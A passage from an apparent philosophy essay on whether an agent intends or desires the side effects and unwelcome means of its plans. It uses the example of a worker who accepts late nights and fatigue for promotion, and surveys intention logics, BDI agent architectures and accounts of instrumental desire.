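| It sets problems for further planning | The worker has to decide which projects to take on and when to do them | The worker never has to work out how to get tired |
| It rules out conflicting intentions | The worker can't take an evening class that clashes with late nights at the office | The worker can plan to sleep in on Sundays, although this will reduce the fatigue |
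| The agent adjusts its behaviour to secure it | When a client cancels a project, the worker asks for another | If the late nights are less tiring than expected, the worker does nothing to make up for it |

On the second mark, Meyer and colleagues note that, for Bratman, an option can be admissible even if it conflicts with what the agent already intends and believes. It depends on whether adopting the new intention would change the belief that causes the conflict. The worker believes that the spring will be exhausting, which seems to conflict with a plan to stay rested. But if the worker plans to sleep in on Sundays, that belief changes and the conflict disappears. The evening class, however, conflicts with the intention to work late, and the worker can't remove that conflict by changing a prediction.

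The worker may still plan around the fatigue. Someone who expects to be exhausted by nine o'clock may book a taxi home instead of driving, but would cancel it if the fatigue never came.

A consequence can also be welcome without being a goal. The worker who leaves late avoids the rush hour and enjoys the empty roads, but if the worker would do nothing to secure this benefit, it is a side effect the worker happens to like. Even a useful consequence may not be a goal. If the worker's manager were impressed by tired faces, fatigue would improve the worker's chances, but it would become a goal only if the worker began to rely on it, perhaps by skipping coffee before meetings with the manager.

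### The side-effect problem

Early logics of belief and intention had trouble keeping side effects out. Writing G(φ) for "the agent has the goal φ" and B(φ) for "the agent believes φ", the unwanted principle is

G(φ) ∧ B(φ → ψ) → G(ψ)

Under this principle, an agent's goals include everything the agent believes will follow from them. If the worker has the goal of working hard and believes that hard work causes fatigue, the worker also has the goal of being tired. If the worker believes that tiredness leads to bad temper at breakfast, being bad-tempered at breakfast becomes a goal too, as does every other effect the worker expects.

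In their lecture notes, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect or package deal problem". "Package deal" fits the way people often deliberate. The worker compares a package of promotion, hard work and fatigue with one of free evenings and no promotion. The fatigue counts against the first package, but the worker chooses it anyway. Because the worker considered and chose the whole package, they may seem to intend everything in it. Bratman replied that an agent can choose a whole package but intend only the parts that play the role of intentions in its planning.

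The principle can follow from the structure of a logic even if nobody adopts it as an axiom. The usual method is to represent an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be as far as the agent believes. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. A second set of worlds represents its goals in the same way. It seems reasonable to require that the goal worlds be among the belief worlds, since an agent shouldn't pursue what it thinks impossible. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, call this requirement "realism". But it has the following result for the worker:

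1. In every belief world where the worker works hard, the worker gets tired.
2. Every goal world is also a belief world.
3. The worker works hard in every goal world.
4. Therefore the worker gets tired in every goal world, and fatigue is a goal.

Step 2 alone leads to an even odder result. Everything the agent believes holds in all its goal worlds, so if it believes that the earth is round and that the sun will rise, it also has these as goals. This direct transfer of beliefs into goals is called the transference problem.

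### Cohen and Levesque's dentist

The standard example of a side effect in this literature is the pain of dental treatment. A patient intends to have a tooth treated and believes that the treatment will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out to show how an agent can foresee side effects without intending all of them.

They accept the argument above for choice. Pain occurs in every world that the patient has chosen, so in a weak sense the patient has chosen it. But an intention must also be a persistent goal, roughly one that the agent believes is not yet achieved and will keep until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. The agent must also believe that its own action can bring the goal about.

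Suppose that before the appointment the patient hears of an anaesthetic that often prevents pain. The patient no longer believes that treatment must hurt, so painless treatment becomes a possibility the patient can choose. Pain is then no longer part of every chosen world, although the patient hasn't felt any and doesn't think it impossible. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and the patient never intended it. Likewise, the worker doesn't intend to be tired if they will later discover that hard work need not be tiring.

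In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff object that this answer works only if the agent eventually gives up the linking belief. Some patients never stop believing that dentistry hurts, and the worker is even less likely to stop believing that hard work is tiring. If the worker keeps this belief and carries out the plan, fatigue remains part of every chosen world until it sets in. The worker also believes that it hasn't set in yet and that the late nights will bring it about. Fatigue then meets all the conditions, so the worker intends it. Herzig and Lorini therefore list two versions of the side-effect principle that a logic of intention should avoid, one in which the agent believes in the link now and one in which the agent will always believe in it.

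The objection seems decisive against this use of persistence. Suppose two workers have the same beliefs and plans this evening, but only one will find a remedy for fatigue next month. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, only the worker who won't find a remedy intends to be tired, even though neither is doing anything this evening in order to become tired.

Persistence also fails to separate fatigue from hard work. A worker who learns that the firm promotes by seniority will stop trying to work hard, although hard work is neither achieved nor impossible. Cohen and Levesque's full definition allows this, since it lets an agent drop a persistent goal for some further reason. But they would then have to explain why learning that work doesn't lead to promotion is a reason to drop a goal, while learning that work doesn't cause fatigue shows that there was no goal to drop. The obvious explanation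 is that work serves the promotion and fatigue doesn't serve anything, which is the distinction persistence was supposed to capture.

### Goal worlds that the agent thinks impossible

Rao and Georgeff's own solution loosens the connection between beliefs and goals. In their logic, each world is a tree whose branches represent the courses of action open to the agent. For every belief world, there must be a goal world that is the same tree with some branches removed. This condition, which they call "strong realism", ensures that the agent believes it has some way to achieve its goals. But there can also be goal worlds that don't correspond to any belief world.

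The worker might have two goal worlds. In one, hard work brings both promotion and fatigue, as the worker expects. In the other, it brings promotion without fatigue, which the worker believes can't happen. Hard work and promotion are goals because they occur in both worlds, while fatigue is not a goal because it occurs in only one. This holds even if the worker always believes that hard work is tiring, because that belief restricts only the belief worlds. The same method deals with the transference problem, since the agent can have a goal world in which the earth isn't round.

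These extra worlds are better understood as leaving a question open than as outcomes the agent hopes for. If fatigue occurs in some goal worlds and not in others, the set represents goals that don't concern fatigue. The agent can still use its beliefs about side effects in planning. Rao and Georgeff's patient, who is certain that the dentist will cause pain, can decide to bring a strong painkiller, whereas having pain as a goal would give the patient a reason not to bring it.

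However, this freedom applies to means as well as to side effects. A worker whose goal is promotion, and who believes that promotion requires hard work, can still have an extra goal world with promotion and no hard work, so hard work need not be a goal. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows the worker to have hard work as a goal but not fatigue, and it also allows the worker to have fatigue as a goal but not hard work. In this logic, an agent's beliefs never require it to adopt new goals, even instrumental ones.

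In this logic, an agent that has the goals φ and φ → ψ also has the goal ψ. A designer could therefore include "promotion → work" among the worker's goals and leave "work → fatigue" among the beliefs, which would give the right answer. But the designer would have to know in advance which consequences are means, much as the designer of the extended BOID has to label each rule.

### The asymmetry thesis

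An agent's goals should still be consistent with its beliefs. Bratman held that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but that it can be rational to intend it without believing that one will, as when one is unsure of success. Rao and Georgeff extended this pair of claims, known as the asymmetry thesis, to goals. The worker shouldn't pursue a promotion while believing that it won't come, but may pursue one that is uncertain.

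When all goal worlds are belief worlds, as in Cohen and Levesque's logic, no goal can contradict a belief, but side effects and known facts also become goals. Rao and Georgeff's extra worlds prevent this, but the agent then only has to believe that some available course of action would reach the goal. They acknowledge the trade-off in a second paper from the same year, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*. Cohen and Levesque's logic, they write, captures some aspects of the asymmetry thesis without solving all the side-effect problems, while Rao and Georgeff's earlier logic solves the problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. They therefore try to combine the two approaches.

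### A version with degrees of belief and desire

A later approach keeps belief and desire apart from the start. In *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give every conceivable situation two scores between 0 and 1. One is its possibility, which represents how plausible the agent finds it. The other is its desirability, which comes from rules about what the agent desires under various conditions. The agent believes φ to the degree that situations without φ are impossible:

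B(φ) = 1 − (the highest possibility of any situation in which φ is false)

It desires φ to the degree that every situation with φ is desirable:

J(φ) = the lowest desirability of any situation in which φ is true

The agent then chooses its goals from its desires by finding the sets of desires that are most possible and taking the most desirable of these. Its goals are therefore consistent with its beliefs. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove a graded form of the asymmetry thesis for goals, in which an agent can't have a goal while believing its opposite beyond a certain degree, but can have a goal without believing it will come about.

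They also prove that an agent need not adopt the side effects of its goals as further goals, however strongly it believes they will occur. Their proof uses a single desire, which they explain as a wish to have a tooth fixed.

| Situation | Possibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth fixed, with pain | 1 | 1 |
| Tooth fixed, without pain | 0 | 1 |
| Tooth not fixed, with pain | Any value | 0 |
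| Tooth not fixed, without pain | Any value | 0 |

The agent is certain that fixing the tooth will hurt, since the only situation with a fixed tooth and no pain has a possibility of 0. But the agent does not desire pain. Pain occurs in two situations, and the one in which the tooth remains unfixed has a desirability of 0, so J(pain) = 0. Since only desires can become goals, the agent's only goal is to have the tooth fixed. Transference fails because an agent can be certain of something without desiring it.

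The agent in the table doesn't mind pain, since it gives a fixed tooth the same score with or without pain. If we add a weaker desire to avoid pain, the agent will still have the goal of getting the tooth fixed.

This approach excludes fatigue from the worker's goals, but it also excludes hard work. If the worker desires only promotion, every situation with promotion scores 1 and all others score 0. In some conceivable situations the worker works hard and isn't promoted, so J(work) = 0. Promotion is therefore the worker's only goal, even if the worker is certain that it requires hard work.

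The designer could include the work by adding a rule that generates a desire for it. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi do something like this in their main example, where a rule gives a researcher a desire for a plane ticket and a hotel room if he believes that a conference in Lisbon has accepted his paper and he desires to present it. The ticket and the room are plainly means, and he can desire them only in the broad sense. A similar rule would give the worker the goal of working hard, but the designer would again have to decide to write a rule for work and none for fatigue.

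### How finely to describe the plan

Some philosophers doubt that there is a firm line between means and side effects, because the same effect can count as either depending on how one describes the plan. Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die. The plan would work just as well if the victims were secretly safe in a deep shelter, as long as they appeared to be dead until the enemy surrendered. On this description, Terror Bomber intends only the appearance of death, and the deaths themselves are a side effect.

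One can describe the worker's plan in the same way. The people who decide on promotions see finished projects but not the effort behind them, so the worker could claim to be pursuing only finished projects, with hard work as a regrettable by-product. Conversely, if one describes the means to promotion more coarsely, as "a winter of exhausting evenings", then fatigue is part of the means.

Defenders of the distinction can answer that the relevant description is the one the agent uses in its own reasoning. If the worker believes that promotion takes hard work and plans on that basis, hard work is a goal. A worker who believes that only appearances count has the goal of looking hardworking, and will behave differently, for instance by watching television all evening and then sending emails at midnight. An observer can describe either plan in many ways, but this doesn't change which belief the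 worker is acting on.

In Bennett's case, Terror Bomber can make the children appear dead only by killing them. He must therefore plan their deaths, avoid anything that would prevent them, and change his target if the children move. The finer description adds a step, making the children appear dead, between the deaths and the enemy's surrender, but the deaths remain a means to that step. Similarly, the worker has to work hard to finish the projects. Fatigue doesn't become a step in the plan on any of these finer descriptions, because the worker isn't using it to achieve anything.

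This answer is less helpful when an effect is very close to the means. The worker can't work hard without using energy, so any plan that prevented the energy use would also prevent the work. The worker would reject such a plan whether or not using energy is a goal. The three marks therefore don't clearly show whether it is one, but for the same reason, the question makes no difference to what the worker will plan or do. Fatigue is not that close to work, since rest or a lighter commute could reduce it without affecting the projects.

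Formal logics are more sensitive to how a goal is described. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent with the goal "φ and ψ" always has the goal ψ. If a designer writes the worker's goal as "work hard and get tired", fatigue becomes a goal, even though it contributes nothing. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic by Su and others that guarantees freedom from side effects, but it gives up the inference from preferring two things together to preferring each. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), Konolige and Pollack reject all "normal" modal logics, in which such inferences are automatic, and argue that their alternative gives a much simpler model of intention.

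Another proposal, from Peet's (2023) *Contrastive Intentions*, is that an agent always intends an action rather than some alternative. On this view, whether the worker intends to get tired depends on the alternative. The worker intends to stay late and get tired rather than go home and miss the promotion, but does not intend to stay late and get tired rather than stay late and feel fine.

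## Whether wanting an end means wanting the means

Several of the logics that excluded fatigue from the worker's goals also excluded hard work, unless the designer added a desire for it. Philosophers on all sides can agree that the reluctant worker desires promotion and works hard because of that desire. They disagree about whether the worker also desires the work, and about what such a desire would be. They usually call a desire for something as a means "instrumental", or sometimes "extrinsic" or "derived", and contrast it with an "intrinsic" or "ultimate" desire for something for its own sake.

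### How desire could spread to the means

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that when we expect pleasure or pain from an object, we feel drawn to it or averse to it, and this feeling extends to the object's causes and effects as reason and experience reveal them. In his view, reason discovers these connections but doesn't move anyone by itself. So the worker's desire for promotion would extend to hard work once the worker learns that hard work brings promotion.

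Hume later traced such a chain back from means to end, in a passage quoted in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox 2020). A man who exercises says, when asked why, that he desires to keep his health, and he desires health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, since avoiding pain is an "ultimate end". The worker would likewise say that the late evenings are for the promotion, and perhaps that the promotion is for money or status.

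The best argument for this account is that it explains long plans in the same way as short ones. A desire and a means-end belief can together produce an action. If they can also produce a new desire, that desire can combine with further beliefs. The worker wants a promotion and so comes to want to work hard. That new desire combines with the belief that a babysitter would free the evenings, and the worker hires one. The worker needn't think about promotion at every step.

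*The Logic of Desire and Deliberation* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, adds a "principle of derived strength", by which a derived desire is as strong as the desire it serves. This seems wrong when the agent is unsure that the means will work. A worker who thought that working late had a one in ten chance of bringing promotion would work late less often than a worker who was certain it would. It is more natural to reduce the strength in proportion to the doubt. If the desire for promotion has a strength of 10, the certain worker's desire to work late would have a strength of 10, and the doubtful worker's a strength of 1.

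Taken literally, Hume's account also extends desire too widely, to the effects of what we want as well as its causes. Promotion may cause envy among colleagues who were passed over, but the worker's desire for promotion doesn't extend to their envy. Hume could drop the reference to effects, since only causes serve as means.

A deeper difficulty is that Hume thinks a feeling spreads from the end to the means, and the worker has no feeling in favour of hard work. Hume can reply that the desire for work is one of the calm passions, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel. But then the only sign of this desire is that the worker plans to work hard and does so. It is then hard to see what Hume adds by saying that desire has spread to hard work, beyond saying that the worker has adopted it as a means.

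### Nothing over and above the desire for the end

Michael Smith's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004) offers a simpler account. It holds that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" (quoted in Cox) the ultimate desire and the means-end belief behind it. Someone who owns a left shoe and its matching right shoe owns a pair, but the pair is not a third thing in addition to the shoes. Likewise, the worker does want to work hard, and this desire consists in wanting promotion and believing that promotion takes hard work. Smith adds that the desire and the belief must stand "in a suitable relation", because a person can have both without connecting them.

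Cox calls this thesis "constitutivism", reports that it is widely accepted, and examines two arguments for it. The more popular one starts from a necessary connection. Suppose Jane desires to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to that, and is fully rational. It seems she must then desire to exercise. The simplest explanation would be that her desire to exercise consists in her desire to stay healthy, her belief about exercise, and her rationality.

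Cox replies that "fully rational" can mean two things, and that the argument fails on both. It may mean that Jane satisfies every principle of rationality. But if one of those principles requires her to desire the means, then her desire to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational, and her rationality can't also be part of what makes up the desire. Likewise, anyone who fully complies with the law has paid their taxes, but paying taxes is part of full compliance, not the other way round. If "fully rational" instead means that Jane is disposed to satisfy the principles, the connection is no longer strictly necessary, because nothing stronger than the laws of nature ensures that a disposition shows itself when the conditions are right.

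Cox prefers an argument about how instrumental desires come and go. Smith observed that they disappear as soon as the agent loses either the desire for the end or the means-end belief. This would be hard to explain if the desire for the end had merely caused a separate desire for the means at some earlier time. But Cox points out that this doesn't rule out a separate desire, since a light goes out when someone turns off the switch, although the light and the switch are distinct. A separate desire could depend on its cause in the same continuous way.

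Cox nonetheless thinks that Smith's account explains the pattern better because it requires fewer mental states. A separate desire would also add nothing, because a rational agent who desires the end and believes the means will achieve it is already disposed to act as if they desired the means. Above all, if instrumental desires were separate states, some should occasionally persist after the desires and beliefs that produced them are gone. Cox calls these "stray" instrumental desires and says that no one has observed any.

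However, ordinary forgetfulness seems to let a desire for a means outlast the belief that supported it. Suppose a worker who wants extra projects only to get promoted hears over lunch that the firm promotes strictly by seniority, and takes this in as gossip. At four o'clock a manager offers an extra project, and the worker says yes, but would say no at once if someone mentioned the lunchtime conversation. The worker no longer believes that projects lead to promotion and has not come to like them for their own sake, yet still wants one.

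Smith could answer that the state that survives until four o'clock is an intention, since intentions resist reconsideration. But wishes about things the agent can't control, which involve no intention, can persist in the same way. The worker may have been hoping that the head of the department would retire and free a senior post, and may keep hoping for this for a while after reading that the firm will abolish the post.

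Memory also weakens the point about economy. People often remember that they wanted something but forget what it was for. A mind that stored only ultimate desires and means-end beliefs would hold fewer states, but it would have to work out what it wanted to do each time. Neither consideration refutes Smith, who could attribute the lapse to how the desire and the beliefs direct attention, but they do suggest that the mind keeps some record of a chosen means.

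### Intention in place of desire

The philosopher David Chan agrees that a separate desire for a means is redundant, but he argues that an account of action doesn't need instrumental desires at all, because intentions can play every role philosophers gave to instrumental desires. For Chan, to desire something is to see it as desirable under some description, while an intention has a different role in practical reasoning. Because an attitude to a mere means differs so much from a desire for an end, he prefers to treat them as two kinds of mental state and to call only the attitude to an end a desire.

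The worker fits this account well, since hard work has all the features of an intended means. The intention explains the babysitter case just as well as Hume's derived desire did. It also provides the stored record that seemed to be missing from Smith's account.

Chan and Smith would disagree about a colleague who also desires promotion and believes that it takes hard work, but goes home at five because free evenings matter more. On Smith's account, the colleague has an instrumental desire to work hard, but other desires outweigh it. On Chan's account, the colleague does not intend to work hard and so has no practical attitude to hard work, only a desire for promotion that the colleague does not act on. If the colleague said "part of me wants to stay", Smith could take the remark literally, while Chan would have to interpret it as being about the promotion.

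Chan's proposal has most trouble with means that the agent can't bring about. A worker who wants promotion may hope that the head of the department will retire, while being fond of the head and seeing nothing desirable in the retirement itself. The worker still seems to want the retirement, but can't intend it. Smith points out that only some means-end beliefs concern actions the agent could perform, so coherence about means and ends is only indirectly connected with intention. Chan could reply that the worker just desires promotion and believes that a retirement would help, but that is what Smith means by an instrumental desire.

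### Two senses of "desire"

One could try to settle the matter by distinguishing a broad sense of "desire" from a narrow one. G. F. Schueler, whom Heathwood quotes, calls the broad sense the "philosophers' sense" and the narrow one "more ordinary". The worker wants to work hard only in the broad sense.

In Wayne Davis's version of the distinction, appetitive desires are for things that appeal to the agent, while volitive desires follow from intentions and respond to reasons and value judgments. Heathwood reports that Davis thinks appetitive desires influence volitive ones but not the other way round. The appeal of the promotion can therefore give the worker a volitive desire to work hard, but that desire can't make the work appealing. Davis does think that both kinds of desire tend to spread from ends to means, and people who long for a holiday often enjoy packing for it. But appetitive desires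 don't always spread this way, as the worker's case shows.

If we ascribe desire in a broad sense to everyone who acts, we can't also use it to explain the action. Thomas Nagel made this point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that whenever someone intentionally pursues a goal, we can appropriately say they desire it, whatever their motive. The desire follows from the pursuit and need not be among its causes. Nagel called desires that rest on reasons "motivated" and contrasted them with "unmotivated" ones such as hunger. His example of a motivated desire is instrumental: wanting to shop for groceries after finding nothing appetising in the refrigerator.

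In *Dimensions of Desire*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2008) makes a related complaint about the claim that people always act on their strongest desires. If we measure strength by effect on behaviour, the claim is trivial, and nobody can tell what a person desires until the person acts. If we measure it by felt intensity, the claim is false, since people can resist what tempts them most. A reader of the essay defended the trivial version by comparing it to the survival of the fittest, a principle that biologists can't test directly but use to construct testable hypotheses. Chappell asked in reply which hypotheses the trivial version yields that don't follow from the weaker claim that desires have some power to motivate.

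Distinguishing the two senses doesn't settle what a desire in the broad sense consists of. Hume, Smith and Chan could all accept both senses and still disagree about whether the worker has a separate state directed at the work. The distinction also allows for motives that aren't desires in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Davis among several philosophers who hold that "true desires" are only some of the states that can move a person to act.

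### Goals that don't begin as desires

Castelfranchi (2014), in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, treats goals as the basic category and desire as one kind of goal, so an intention need not originate in a desire. In his theory, forming an intention depends on the agent's beliefs about such things as costs, consequences and its own competence.

Henry Sidgwick denied in the nineteenth century that adopting an end is a matter of desire. In a passage Chappell quotes, Sidgwick blames "a defective psychological analysis" for the view that to adopt an end is to have a preponderant desire for it. He says introspection shows that adopting a paramount end is quite distinct from desiring it and belongs with acts of will.

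The best reason to agree with Sidgwick is that people fail to pursue ends they have adopted. Suppose that an employee resolves to get promoted and then goes home at five every night. If adopting an end meant desiring it most, the employee's behaviour would show only that they now wanted free evenings more, and it would not be irrational. It seems more accurate to say that the employee still has the end but is failing to take the means. Kant had this failure in mind when he wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the means. Sidgwick was writing about ends, but his point also applies to means. If people can adopt an end without a preponderant desire for it, we don't need to find such a desire to explain why they adopt a means.

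A defender of the broad sense of "desire" will say that this is a matter of vocabulary. Castelfranchi says that every desire is a goal but not every goal is a desire. Someone who uses "desire" for any state that moves an agent can call the remaining goals desires too, and nothing in the agent's mind will be different. The case of the reluctant worker also doesn't settle what makes an undesired goal motivate an agent, because the worker's intention begins in a desire for promotion. The case supports only the claim that the intended action needs no desire of its own.

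### If the work turns out to be unnecessary

Suppose a senior manager resigns in January and the firm promotes the worker at once, before any of the late evenings. Has the worker missed out on anything?

Chappell's *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) contains a similar case. A prisoner wants to escape and believes that a hacksaw would help. He might get the hacksaw, find it useless and remain in prison, or get it and escape, or escape without one. Chappell thinks that the prisoner gets everything he wants in both cases where he escapes, and that if he remains in prison he can't console himself with having got the hacksaw. If he escaped without a hacksaw, he wouldn't be frustrated at still lacking one. The worker with the January promotion is in the same position, and a worker who worked hard all winter for nothing would find little comfort in having done so.

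A commenter objected that the argument applies to the escape as well as the hacksaw. The prisoner may want to escape only to be with his family, and he would not say "at least I escaped" if he never saw them again. Perhaps he wants even to be with them only for the sake of a good life. Chappell replied that many people want time with their families for its own sake and would value it whatever else went wrong. The worker's promotion could be a means too, if the worker would lose interest in a senior post that brought no money, authority or status.

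The test shows whether the means attracted the agent, not whether the agent wanted it as a means. The father who longs to see top grades on his son's report card would be disappointed by mediocre ones even if a good university had already admitted the boy. The worker feels no such disappointment, and so never desired hard work in the narrow sense.

This doesn't refute Hume. On his account, the worker wants to work hard because of a belief that it will bring promotion. The desire lapses when the worker no longer needs the work, and a lapsed desire can't be frustrated. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that we may will certain actions as means, but they must become indifferent to us once we discover that they don't cause what we want. He was slightly wrong about the reluctant worker, who after the January promotion finds hard work as unwelcome as it was before it was useful, rather than becoming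 indifferent to it.

Chappell was mainly asking which desires it is good for a person to fulfil, and allowed that other purposes might call for a different theory. Someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one feels tempted to eat it and, in everyday speech, desires to, although eating it would do them no good. The hacksaw example shows that getting the means is no benefit in itself. A psychologist could accept this and still find that the prisoner had a separate mental state directed at the hacksaw.

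### Counting one motive twice

Chappell also argues that a prisoner who escapes with a hacksaw doesn't get more of what he wants than one who escapes without it, because counting both the hacksaw and the escape would be double-counting.

The same mistake could distort an account of motivation. Suppose the worker's desire for promotion has a strength of 10 and the desire for free evenings has a strength of 15, so the worker ought to go home. If the desire for promotion produces a desire to work hard, also with a strength of 10, and the two add up, the desires in favour of staying late total 20 and the worker stays. Desires of the same strength to hire a babysitter and to ask for a larger project would bring the total to 40. Dividing the plan into enough steps could then make the motivation to pursue it outweigh any competing desire.

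A derived desire must therefore transmit the strength of the original without adding to it, but it can still be a real state. A cheque for £100 doesn't make the account holder £100 richer, but the cheque exists and can be used for things that the account balance can't. Similarly, a stored desire for the means might help the worker remember and plan, even if it added no force of its own. The argument rules out adding its strength to that of the original, but ruling out separate instrumental desires would require Cox's stronger claim that they would make no difference to anything.

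Smith avoids double-counting because on his account there is no second state to count. The broad sense of "desire" requires more care. The worker's broad desire to stay late already reflects the worker's comparison of promotion with free evenings, so it can't also count as a further consideration in favour of staying.

Motives can legitimately add up when a means serves more than one end. If working hard would bring a promotion and also help a friend on the same team, the worker has two motives for it. Together they may outweigh the loss of free evenings, even if neither could alone.

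### Explaining reluctance

Someone can lack any desire for a means without being reluctant to take it. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman considers a person who crosses the street to buy groceries, and doubts that wanting to cross feels like anything. Such a person isn't attracted to crossing the street, but isn't reluctant either. The worker is reluctant because something about the work repels them, or because it requires them to give up something they like. Each position has to combine this aversion with whatever moves the worker to work.

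| Position | What moves the worker to work hard | What makes the worker reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Desire spreads to the means | A derived desire to work hard | An aversion to the same work |
| An instrumental desire is nothing extra | The desire for promotion, with the belief that it takes hard work | An aversion to the work, and a desire for the evenings it takes up |
| Intention takes the place of desire | An intention to work hard | A desire that the intention overrides |
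| "Desire" has two senses | A broad desire to work hard | Narrow desires that favour going home |
| Desire is one kind of goal | The goal of working hard, which serves the goal of promotion | A desire that conflicts with the goal of working hard |

Hume's account fits the worker's case least well. It implies that the worker both desires hard work and is averse to it, much as a dieter can be both tempted and alarmed by a cake. But the work has no appeal for the worker, whose conflict is between promotion and free evenings. The worker would welcome both but believes they can't be had together. The other positions can all describe the conflict in this way.

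Reluctance is also a reason to keep the narrow sense of "desire" separate when judging how well someone's life is going. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a month resisting constant cravings. In the behavioural sense, he most wants not to smoke at every moment of that month, and he gets what he wants. Yet he would call the month terrible and never want to repeat it. In a second version, he dies at the end of the month of an aneurysm unrelated to smoking, so no later benefit makes up for it. The worker's winter could go the same way if the firm closed in the spring. Anyone who counted each late evening as a satisfied desire would have to say that the winter had gone well.

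### Attention, wanting and liking

Recent theories of desire disagree about whether the worker desires to work hard because they disagree about what desire is. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, divide the classical theories into those on which desire is essentially a motivation and those on which it is a positive evaluation. A purely motivational theory implies that the worker desires to work hard. On an evaluative theory, to desire something is to represent it as good in some way. The worker thinks hard work is useful but otherwise unpleasant, so the answer depends on whether the theory counts being useful as a way of being good.

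In their work on addiction since 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish the brain circuits for "wanting" something from those for "liking" it. Wanting, in this sense, is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and liking is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together. According to Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*, the desire for ordinary food settles at a level that matches the satisfaction the food gives. Addictive drugs produce an artificial signal that can make the desire for them grow without limit, so addicts may keep taking a drug that they know will bring little pleasure.

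The worker neither wants nor likes hard work in the neuroscientists' sense. An addict who wants a drug without liking it feels a strong pull towards it, often against their better judgment. The worker feels no pull and works hard because they judge that promotion requires it. If both learned that the thing they were pursuing was useless, the worker would stop, while the addict might crave the drug as much as before. The broad sense of "desire" must therefore refer to something other than this kind of wanting or liking. The research does affect the narrow sense, because finding something attractive in itself normally includes both the pull and the expectation of pleasure, and addiction shows that one can occur without the other.

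*On Strength of Desires*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, uses Robinson and Berridge's findings to reject the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. It also rejects the theory that they are dispositions to act. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed action from reflexes, conditioned responses and habits. According to the abstract, only goal-directed action involves desires, so many dispositions to act are not desires. And a desire for something impossible may not dispose anyone to act. It proposes instead that a desire is a motivational state that directs attention, and that a desire's strength is its power to do so.

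On this theory, the question about means could have an answer that doesn't depend on how people use the word "desire". If the worker had a separate desire for hard work, they might notice opportunities to work as a hungry person notices bakeries, even when they weren't thinking about promotion. If they noticed such opportunities only while thinking about promotion, the desire for promotion would be enough to explain it. But an intention can also direct attention, so evidence that the worker noticed them at other times would count against Smith more clearly than against Chan.

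Other recent work supports distinguishing goals from felt desires. *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of a book on how people explain actions, argues that many philosophers confuse affective desires with goal states, which are quite distinct. The same book gives pleasure and displeasure a role in almost all decisions. The two claims are compatible in the worker's case, since the pleasant prospect of promotion can motivate the decision without making the work pleasant.

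Burdman argues that the strength of a desire has no single measure. It may lie in how intensely the person feels the desire, how highly they value its object, how much it motivates them, how often it recurs or how long it lasts, and none of these is more basic than the others. Burdman intends the account to cover only intrinsic desires, although wanting to cross the street for groceries is an instrumental one. If the account also covered desires for means, there would be no single answer to how much the worker wants to work hard, because the worker is strongly motivated until the spring but never feels the desire.

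### What is verbal and what is not

Much of the dispute is about the word "desire". On all five positions, the worker finds promotion attractive and hard work unattractive, believes that promotion requires hard work, has chosen to work hard, and would stop if that belief changed. The worker desires to work hard in the broad sense of the word but not in the narrow sense, and insisting that the worker "really" does or does not desire it adds nothing to this description.

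There is also a factual disagreement about how the mind is organised. Cox treats it as an empirical question whether the state that plays the role of an instrumental desire consists of the desire for the end and the means-end belief, or is a separate state that they cause. Psychologists might find evidence in wishes that outlast their reasons or in what catches people's attention. Smith's account seems right that the worker's motivation comes from the desire for promotion, since nothing else is needed to supply it. It is less convincing as a complete account of the worker's attitude to hard work, because a worker who has decided to work hard also intends to do it. The colleague who goes home at five has the same desire and belief but not the intention.

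Chan's proposal also raises the substantive question of whether we have the same kind of attitude to the means we choose as to means we reject or can't control. The worker plans to work hard but only hopes that the head of the department will retire. If both attitudes are instrumental desires, both combine a desire for promotion with a belief about what would help. But only the attitude to hard work gives the worker something to do.

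## Formal tests of whether desire passes to the means

Philosophers can leave open whether the reluctant worker has a separate desire for hard work, but the designer of an artificial agent needs a rule. If an agent desires promotion and believes that promotion requires hard work, its program has to store hard work as a desire, as a goal or intention, as both, or as neither. Researchers have published several such rules, which give quite different results for the worker.

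### Goals as a subset of desires

Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, assume that an agent's goals are always a subset of its desires. Their agent works out what it desires in its present circumstances, selects goals from those desires, and then looks for plans. It can never adopt a goal that it doesn't desire.

Boella and colleagues' main example is a politician who wants to be re-elected and would rather not raise public spending. He has lost faith in a liberal policy but still believes that higher spending would reduce unemployment and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected, so he plans to spend more. Higher spending is an unwelcome means, like the worker's late evenings, and it never becomes one of his goals. In one version, his goals include not raising spending, although his plan raises it. In another, he takes his priorities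 into account and has re-election as his only goal. The second version better fits their own definition, which requires the agent's plans to achieve every goal in the selected set.

Under this rule, promotion is the worker's goal and hard work is only a plan. But the architecture represents a plan by listing which desires and goals it achieves and which it doesn't. Taking the manager out to dinner every night would therefore be the same plan as hard work if it also secured promotion and used up the evenings. The worker couldn't hire a babysitter in order to work, because the architecture doesn't represent work as something to bring about.

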